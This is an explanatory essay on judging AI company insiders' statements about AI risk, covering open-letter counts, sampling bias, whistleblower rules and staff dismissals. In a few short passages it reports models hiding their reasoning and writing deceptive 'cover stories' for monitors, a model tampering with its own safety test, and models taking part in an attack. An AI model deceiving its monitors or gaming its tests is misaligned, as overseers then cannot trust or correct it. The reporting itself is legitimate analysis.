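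Another poll from 2026 has a similar limitation. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" could include a programmer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website as well as a researcher at Google DeepMind, so the finding may not apply to frontier companies. If it does, employees there will underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried, and their reports of what "everyone here thinks" will be less reliable, whether they describe colleagues as worried or unconcerned.

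### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI would then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It argues that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

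The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), overstates the request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it more accurately as a request for help in building tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

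A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It contained 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The last row includes six people from Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. It also seems to include Meta's chief AI scientist, who is listed under "Meta AI", so the company totals are slightly off. No signatory named xAI as their employer, so the letter provides no evidence of opinion there.

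The list grew quickly. The letter's site showed 1,171 names the next day, and the blogger thezvi soon reported 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By early August, Simon Willison was quoting 1,324 on his weblog. Articles that give different totals usually describe the same letter on different days.

Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names. Readers can look up most of the others, though a few gave only a single name. Readers have to trust the organisers that the anonymous signatories work where the list says they do.

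Several people who had spoken publicly by October were already on the list of signatories in July. Evan Hubinger signed, as did Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe from the Palisade films. Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. Adding the number of signatories to the number of staff who spoke publicly would count these people twice.

Senior managers also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies told CNN that they supported the idea, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, which takes little courage and may require little conviction. This could explain part of Anthropic's large share of the list, but Meta's chief AI scientist also signed, and only 62 of his colleagues had joined him by the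 end of the day.

### What signatories wrote

Seventy of the 1,134 signatories added a public comment in a personal capacity, and some described what they saw at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud said that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments for him.

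About eight of the 70 comments refer explicitly to people keeping or losing control of AI, and a few more imply it. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety testing platform at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the measures for controlling it were not on track to be ready. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself "past our control in two years or four".

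Other comments on the same page contradict that last claim about colleagues. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet and only wanted the option to slow down. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google expected attempts to pace AI to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.

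Signatories also wanted different things from the tools. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at the same company, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that a badly designed pause would put AI in the hands of a few people. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security abilities of frontier models, but feared attacks by armies of AI agents on poorly protected hospitals and schools, which is a fear of misuse rather than of losing control.

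The signatories who left comments may be more alarmed than the typical signatory. Only 6% of signatories left one, and Bensinger noticed in 2021 that respondents with high estimates of the risk wrote many more substantive comments than the others.

### From signatures to a share of staff

Many signatories are not researchers, so dividing each company's signatories by the size of its research staff does not give the share of researchers who are worried. The list includes recruiters, sales staff, a lawyer and a content producer. Many others gave no job title, and "member of technical staff" covers people who build mobile apps and infrastructure as well as scientists.

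The right denominator is just as unclear. One of Google's signatories handles security for media and entertainment clients at Google Cloud, and one of Meta's works in its Reality Labs division. A sound calculation would require each company to publish the size of its research staff in July 2026 and say which signatories were part of it.

The percentage of staff who signed an open letter depends heavily on which groups are counted. Suppose a company employs 4,000 people, including 1,000 researchers, and 400 employees sign, 250 of them researchers. Then 10% of the staff and 25% of the researchers have signed. Dividing all 400 signatories by the 1,000 researchers would wrongly give 40%.

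Even the correct percentage would measure willingness to sign. The share of staff who fear losing control of AI, f, also depends on how common the fear is in each group:

f = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The share of staff who sign an open letter can be higher or lower than the share who fear losing control of AI, because some signatories may not have this fear and some other staff may. Suppose 20% of staff signed. If half of the signatories and 5% of the others have the fear, the overall share is 14%. If 90% of signatories and 40% of the others have it, the overall share is 50%.

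Signatories signed a text that describes a "real risk", so most of them presumably accept that there is one, but they did not say how large they think it is. Hadfield and Sawyer show that someone can sign mainly to keep an option open, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature a conflicted endorsement. The Asilomar Principles, an earlier joint statement on AI, provide an even clearer example. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Yann LeCun agreed to them although he is sceptical that AI threatens humanity's existence.

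Employees who did not sign may be just as worried as those who did. Some were probably on holiday or never saw the letter. Others may distrust the American government, consider the request too weak, or not want their employer to see their name. Nearly 200 people added their names between 28 July and early August, and most of them were presumably already worried about AI before then.

A small random sample would be more informative than a long list of volunteers. If someone drew 200 researchers at random from a company's staff list and all of them answered, the result would usually fall within about seven percentage points of the true share of researchers who are concerned. Getting all 200 to answer would be difficult, but the people running the survey would at least know who had refused.

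Support for such letters also depends heavily on what they ask for. In 2023, leaders of AI companies other than Elon Musk did not sign a letter asking for a pause, but they supported a statement about existential risk that asked for no restrictions. Far fewer employees have signed letters that make demands. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which asked for freedom to criticise the companies, had 13 signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

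In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. Nine months later, 863 people from the same two companies signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day. Better models and the attack on Hugging Face had probably made some of them more afraid, but fear alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The employers' positions probably mattered too, since both companies supported the 2026 letter, whereas the 2025 statement would have banned what they were trying to build.

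## Who agrees to speak, and how that skews the picture

Signing an open letter takes a minute, but an interview with an insider reaches the public only after several steps. The person must join an AI company, perhaps move into safety work or resign, receive an invitation, accept it and have the interview published. At each step, staff who fear losing control of AI may be more or less likely to continue than their colleagues. The people readers hear from can therefore be much more worried than the workforce as a whole, or much calmer.

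### Joining, safety work and leaving

Selection starts before employees are hired. The companies attract the "deep believers" whom participants described to Field and colleagues. But some of the most frightened people may never apply, because they think the companies are building something too dangerous to exist. It is unclear whether selection makes the workforce more or less worried overall.

Some researchers may have feared AI before they joined an AI company, which makes their fear weaker evidence of danger. This doesn't distort a count of worried insiders, because people who never joined aren't insiders. People who joined as sceptics are useful witnesses because they didn't arrive with that fear. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, arrived in 2023 doubting both the optimists and the doomers. By the time he resigned in autumn 2026, he could no longer rule out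 the arguments for catastrophic risk, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. The writer found him worth listening to, but wondered whether he had absorbed the assumptions of his workplace over three years. Robinson's change of mind fits that explanation about as well as the simpler one, that he saw things outsiders can't.

Robinson is also easy to misclassify. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, describes him as not that worried about existential risk and concerned mainly with more ordinary failures. A count of alarmed former employees would probably still include him.

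Safety teams, which worried employees have a reason to join, are overrepresented in Palisade's From Inside films. Judging by how much requires knowing how big those teams are, and the companies don't publish the figure. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but didn't give their own.

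By Glass.ai's figures, about 3.4% of employees are safety staff. At that rate, two out of three random samples of 12 employees would include none. If the true share were three times as high, a sample of 12 would include about one on average. But safety researchers study how models fail, so part of their extra worry may come from better information. Their views could be a good guide to the danger even if they don't reflect what the workforce thinks.

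Resignations skew the mix of opinion among former staff far more than among current staff. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 300 are worried. If 10% of the worried employees and 2% of the others leave in one year, 30 worried people and 14 unworried people leave. Former staff are then 68% worried, while the share among current staff falls only from 30% to 28%.

Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that several safety staff had resigned from major companies in the months before September 2026. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". Ghaffary gives no figure for other departures, and people who leave for a better salary seldom publish an essay about it, so readers who know of departures only from such essays will overestimate how many people left out of fear.

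### Invitation, acceptance and publication

Interviewers mostly invite people they can reach. Palisade Research approached its own contacts. *About Palisade* lists the organisation's aims as making policymakers aware of AI risks and slowing potentially dangerous research, and an organisation with those aims tends to know people who share them. It can still report answers that contradict its views, but readers could judge this better if they knew who it approached.

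The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, quoted in *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, called the selection of participants pseudo-random. It favoured a range of opinions and backgrounds, senior people, and people who were easy to contact. The last criterion favours people with a public profile, who may already be used to giving their opinions.

Recruiting through an institution brings other problems. Partnership on AI's *Appendix 2*, a guide to research with workers, compares recruiting through a supportive employer with recruiting through a union. The employer can give full permission, but the researchers then have to protect people's freedom to refuse and to speak openly. A union lets workers take part independently, but its active members may face more scrutiny from managers and may have learned more about a technology's effects through organising than their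 coworkers know. A study of AI company staff that recruited through the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff would have the same problems as one that recruited through a union, while one that recruited through the personnel department would probably understate staff's concern.

Survey researchers usually suspect that people who are concerned about a subject are more likely to accept an invitation to take part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, with an estimated response rate of 10%, and suggests that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) raises the same suspicion on another subject, paid survey workers who let a language model write their answers. These are informed guesses, since the researchers never learned the views of the people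 who didn't respond.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that AI able to do most human jobs would one day exist, and to give the probability that its long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability |
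|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest estimates. Weighting each group's mean by the number of replies gives about 17%, close to the 18% that Müller and Bostrom report for everyone. Weighting by the number invited gives about 12%. So nearly a third of the apparent concern came from the more worried groups replying at higher rates. Their concern may not be why they replied more often, because Müller and Bostrom had helped organise the conferences that the first two groups attended, and people tend to answer someone they have met.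 The 12% figure also assumes that people who didn't reply would have answered like those in their group who did.

Publication is the last stage at which testimony is filtered. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews by the launch. If, hypothetically, all 12 participants were worried, the share among all 22 could be anything from 55% to 100%. Newspaper readers usually have less information than that. In the Axios report mentioned earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) does not say how many people she approached or how many told her they were unconcerned. She does report that some insiders believe researchers can fix the control problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

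### How far acceptance can shift a result

Suppose a share p of staff are worried, worried staff accept an invitation at rate a, and the others accept at rate b. The share of worried people in the sample is then:

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If 30% of 1,000 invited employees were worried, and 20% of the worried and 5% of the rest accepted, the sample would have 60 worried participants and 35 unworried ones, making it 63% worried. Inviting ten times as many people would still give 63%, because only the ratio between the two acceptance rates matters. If worried staff were instead half as likely to accept as the others, perhaps because they feared their employer, the same workforce would appear to be 18% worried.

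Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 ranked automated AI research among the gravest AI risks. If researchers with this concern had been four times as likely to accept, the true share among those invited would be 50% instead of 80%. In that case, 22% of the 91 concerned researchers would have accepted, compared with 5.5% of the 91 others. The study neither rules this out nor shows that it happened.

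Small differences at each stage of selection multiply. In a hypothetical case, worried staff are 1.5 times as likely as their colleagues to be on an interviewer's list, to accept if asked, and to appear in the published version if interviewed. They would then be about 3.4 times as likely to reach the public, and a workforce that was 30% worried would look 59% worried, even if nobody tried to mislead.

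### Bounds that need no assumptions

Nobody knows the real acceptance rates, but a reader can calculate the result in the two most extreme cases. Field and colleagues did not interview 157 of the 182 people they invited. If none of the 157 shared the concern, the share among all those invited is 20 / 182, or 11%. If all of them did, it is (20 + 157) / 182, or 97%.

The distance between such bounds always equals the share of people who didn't take part, here 86 percentage points. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, and a figure of 11% would require everyone who didn't take part to be unconcerned. But the data alone can't rule out that possibility, so anyone who wants a narrower range needs an argument about why people declined.

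The bounds also apply only to the 182 people on the list, who included academics and staff of other firms. Field and colleagues do not report how many worked at frontier companies. Nobody can calculate even this wide a range for the 11 insiders.

### Colleagues who think alike

Agreement among many researchers is less convincing when they regularly talk to each other. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one employee wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. If the members of that chat had already discussed his argument, reporters who heard it from several of them would learn little more than they had from Coxon.

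Colleagues also share evidence. Two engineers who watched the same model cheat on the same test have a good reason to agree, but their agreement is based on only one test.

Statisticians measure such overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one colleague's opinion gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone in a group always agrees. For n witnesses in groups of m, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent people who would give an equally precise estimate, is:

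n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 12 hypothetical witnesses came from three teams of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between teammates' views, they would count as 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4.8 independent witnesses. If half were worried, the usual margin of error would grow from about ±28 percentage points to about ±45. Adding witnesses from the same team would hardly help, since 100 people from a single team would count as about two at the same correlation.

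The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and an interviewer could estimate the real figure only by recording each participant's team. The formula also accounts only for chance, so it can't correct the result if all three teams are more worried than the rest of the company.

### Choosing witnesses for what they know

Purposive sampling means picking participants for their knowledge or point of view instead of at random. Field and colleagues defend it by saying that they wanted a range of opinion among leading researchers, deliberately including contrarians, and that they make no claim about consensus. This is the right method for finding out why people expect something, because a random sample of company staff would include many people who had never thought about automated AI research.

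Random sampling is also a poor way to find secrets. Suppose five people in a hypothetical company of 1,000 know that a model tampered with its own safety test. A random sample of 25 employees has only a 12% chance of including any of them. A reporter needs to find only one of them, and will do much better by asking around for people on the right team.

Mills's sources said that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher who had read records of this behavior could reveal it, and it would be just as true if 90% of the company had never heard of it.

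In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that holding the companies to account depends on staff who object, investigative journalists and well-informed critics. One of his examples is the leaked text of a draft federal law that, by his account, Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin thinks this would make it too hard to stop training. Readers who disagree can still learn what the draft contained from the leaked text, without surveying Anthropic's staff.

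The defence no longer holds when a purposive study reports proportions, as Field and colleagues do in their abstract with the figure of 20 out of 25. One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* suggested that interviewers use their editorial judgement and say so openly. That would be honest, and it would leave measuring how many people are worried to studies designed to do it.

### Better samples

A study of how willingness to speak skews the picture would start from a list of company staff. Surveys of AI researchers usually sample people who have published conference papers, which leaves out company employees who don't publish. Glass.ai's search suggests that an outsider could assemble a rough staff list from public profiles, though vague job titles would make this harder. A complete list would have to come from the companies. They could give it to an independent researcher, who would select people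 from it without telling the companies who had been chosen.

When interviewers invite people at random, who gets asked doesn't depend on whom they know, and neutral wording can make people's opinions matter less to whether they accept. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers emailed people who had published machine learning papers and told them only that the topic was related to AI. Only 6.2% took part, so hiding the subject does not persuade busy people to answer. Of the 582 who began, 502 finished. When people learn the topic only after starting, researchers can count those who leave once they see the questions.

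Survey researchers can also compare the people who answered with those who didn't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) looked up 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found that they differed little from respondents in citations, seniority, gender or country. This is only partly reassuring, because people who are similar in these ways can still disagree about AI.

To learn what non-respondents think, someone has to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. A better-funded team could offer a single question, a phone call or a fee, which *Expert Survey* (2025) also considered after only 53 experts replied. Suppose 60 of 200 invited employees accept, and 42 of them (70%) are worried. The team then persuades 30 randomly chosen refusers to answer one question, and nine (30%) are worried. If the same share of all 140 refusers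 is worried, that adds 42 people, and the estimate for the whole group falls to 84 of 200, or 42%.

Quotas by team would prevent safety researchers from dominating the sample. If they made up 10% of a company's research staff but half of the sample, and 80% of them were worried compared with 30% of everyone else, the sample would show 55% worried instead of the correct 35%. Spreading 12 interviews over 12 teams would also reduce the problem of colleagues who think alike. Quotas can't correct for selection within a team, because the one person from the product group who agrees to talk may be its only worried member.

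Company staff may also need extra invitations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents to its 2019 survey of machine learning researchers were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) acknowledges that it included too few industry researchers, given their influence.

Publishing the number of refusals would take almost no effort. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) did this for a small panel. Its table of the 32 experts invited shows that four of the eight from industry answered, compared with five of the 12 academics. The paper adds that six of the people who didn't respond were not known to be working on the subject, so they may have had an innocent reason for not answering. Journalists could publish similar figures without identifying anyone. A sentence such as "we contacted 90 employees, 26 spoke to us and seven of those were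 not worried" would let readers work out the smallest and largest possible share of the 90 who were worried.

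## Contracts, money and loyalty as influences on what insiders say

Staff who agree to an interview may still hold back or exaggerate. Contracts, loyalty and fear of dismissal discourage criticism. Shares in the company, a later career in advocacy and the wish to please an interviewer can also bias answers, sometimes making them more alarming.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and Sayidali and colleagues write that he put nearly $2 million at risk rather than sign a lifelong agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that it has since removed the policy.

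Such a contract skews testimony in the company's favor, because people who sign it may praise the company but not criticize it. If someone left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing critical at the time, that is weak evidence that they were content.

Kokotajlo was one of 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their statement that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

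A second dispute followed in July. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that insiders said OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. That October it became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy.

Employees still have to keep company secrets, even when no non-disparagement agreement restricts their opinions. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can tell a journalist "I'm frightened" but may not be able to describe the test that frightened them.

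Loyalty can affect testimony without any contract. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return. The few who don't sign such a letter are conspicuous, so it is hard to know how many of the 95% would have signed in a secret ballot. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and two other safety-minded employees appear not to have signed. Within six months, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed one of the four and the other three had left. This doesn't show that they went because they hadn't signed, since people who distrusted Altman also had more reason to leave.

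### Company policies and whistleblower laws

In January 2026, OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from three pages to 13. Employees can now report "AI Safety Concerns", a separate category that includes unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. A compliance team coordinates the process, which reduces the role of company lawyers, whose duty is to OpenAI, not the person reporting.

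AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that OpenAI's policy at least partly meets eight of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI considers the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company, but doubts that employees could enforce its promises in court. Most American technology staff work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The policy also has no appeals process or separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

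Other companies disclose less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI answered that they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private. Anthropic has since published one on breaches of its own safety rules. By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published any.

AIWI warns that reporting a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal law. That figure isn't enough to establish this. If 90 of every 100 whistleblowers reported internally and all 100 faced the same risk, 90% of the cases would still involve internal reports. Most whistleblowers probably do report internally first, since three quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator had done so. AIWI's advice to see an independent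 lawyer beforehand is sensible whether or not internal reporting is riskier.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects AI company staff who disclose certain safety risks. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the threshold is high, since the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee with a moderate worry therefore has a reason to keep quiet or to describe the risk as catastrophic. There is no evidence that anyone has exaggerated for this reason.

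The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law. The EU's AI Act adds protections for staff of AI companies, and officials opened a secure reporting tool in late 2025. In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

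These laws mainly help people who report a danger to a manager or an official. An employee who describes the same danger to an academic or a film-maker has much less reason to feel protected.

### Awareness and trust

Legal protection does little for employees who don't know how to use it. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports, from interviews with current and former insiders, that many do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider admitted to knowing little about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected an official report to have "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than lead to dismissal. Such retaliation, like less interesting work or a slower promotion, would be hard to prove.

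AIWI does not say how many interviews it conducted or how many people it means by "many", so the two quotations show only that these worries exist. Its staff questionnaire could supply the missing percentages once AIWI publishes the results.

AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection, which affects how far its findings can be relied on. Its founder, Karl Koch, also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so AIWI's findings and that article are not independent assessments of the law. Insiders who trust their employer's system have less reason to contact a whistleblower group, so AIWI may hear from fewer of them. But AIWI gave OpenAI credit for its new policy, which a group determined to find fault might not have done.

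Koch told Transformer that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also mentions the letter without naming the company, so its account may come from Koch too. If he is right, at least one company threatened an outside group for asking how it treats whistleblowers, and its employees might reasonably expect less patience if they asked the same thing.

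### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all publicly criticised the company or the industry. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Balesni had posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

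A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI dismissed three researchers. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of leaking information, which he denies. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

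| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

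OpenAI says the dismissed employees broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that each had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that staff were not approved to use Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard. OpenAI might have objected to how she used the access, but she says she shared nothing.

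The researchers say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. The blogger thezvi, a strong critic of OpenAI, concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to withhold details. Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Alarming opinions alone can't have been grounds for dismissal, because 330 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter on its first day and the company did not dismiss them all. Close work with outside evaluators is a more plausible motive, since it combines criticism with access to secrets. Such work also gives employees opportunities to break confidentiality rules, so the pattern fits both accounts.

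Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. Some evidence also suggests that not all employees are silent. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and criticised its safety culture, Joshua Achiam, who still worked there, publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", according to thezvi. But thezvi found no current OpenAI employee who would comment on the dismissals.

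Signal encrypts messages in transit, but this doesn't help if an employer persuades the recipient to unlock their phone. Deleting messages protects a source, but Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited it as a reason for dismissing them. An interviewer who promises an employee confidentiality therefore can't promise that the employer will never see the conversation, or that it will think well of an employee who hid it.

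The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic has one such rule in its agreement with METR, under which Anthropic employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as the design of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI made its own agreements with four evaluators in November. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under these agreements, Apollo Research may not publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers of its reports may know that some testimony is missing, but not what the employee said.

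### Are warnings good advertising?

Some critics suspect insiders of exaggerating the danger. A researcher who says that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) mentions critics who had long thought that unrealistic doomsday scenarios helped AI researchers.

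Defenders of the insiders reply that deliberate hype is unlikely because warnings invite regulation. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into AI safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and New York City's council considered ten bills. Few sales teams would want that attention. But regulation can take years, and a company may need to raise money much sooner. A large company may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or a weak law that prevents a stronger one. The prospect of regulation makes deliberate hype less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially for executives, who speak to both investors and legislators.

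The content of a warning is better evidence of whether it is marketing. That suspicion is most plausible when a warning makes the technology sound godlike. It hardly applies when a warning accuses the company of carelessness, since that would not help sell its products. For example, Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI, said that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience in aircraft safety or in preventing nuclear meltdowns. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

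A claim that advertises a product can still be true. A drug company that calls its new painkiller dangerously strong may be boasting, but a doctor would still want to test the dose.

### Shares, careers and causes

Employees who own shares may gain when investors believe in powerful AI, and so may former staff, who often keep the shares they have earned. But an individual employee usually has more to lose than to gain financially from giving a public warning. In an invented example, an employee holds $4 million in shares, half of them not yet vested. If a warning raised the company's value by 1%, far more than is likely for a huge company, the employee would gain $40,000. A 5% chance of being dismissed and losing the unvested half would mean an expected loss of $100,000.

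A stock market listing increases the pressure because employees who hope to sell their shares soon have a reason not to frighten buyers. Anthropic filed for one in October 2026, and thezvi noted differences between its message to investors and its other rhetoric. The filing is weak evidence of what employees believe, because companies describe risks in such documents partly to avoid being sued for hiding them, and describe opportunities to attract buyers.

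Kokotajlo's decision to risk nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because people seldom risk that much for a claim they think is false. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. It also does not show that others who left were sincere. Some of them may have had little equity at stake or a better job waiting.

Some former employees, such as Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project and Jeffrey Ladish at Palisade, are now paid to work on the risks of AI. A person whose salary, reputation and friends depend on a danger may find it hard to conclude that the danger has passed. The usual reply is that the concern came before the job. Kokotajlo wrote when he left that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, so his later job can't explain why he first held that view, though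 it could explain why he still does. A reader could check whether he has ever revised an estimate to be less alarming, and whether he gave reasons.

The same suspicion applies to insiders who play down the danger. Companies pay current staff to build the systems they are assessing, and Yann LeCun has his own new AI firm and investors to satisfy. Discounting everyone with an interest would exclude almost all insiders, so it makes more sense to give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest. For example, hype and loyalty are poor explanations for a capabilities researcher admitting that a safeguard failed, or a campaigner admitting that one worked.

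### Question wording and the interviewer's views

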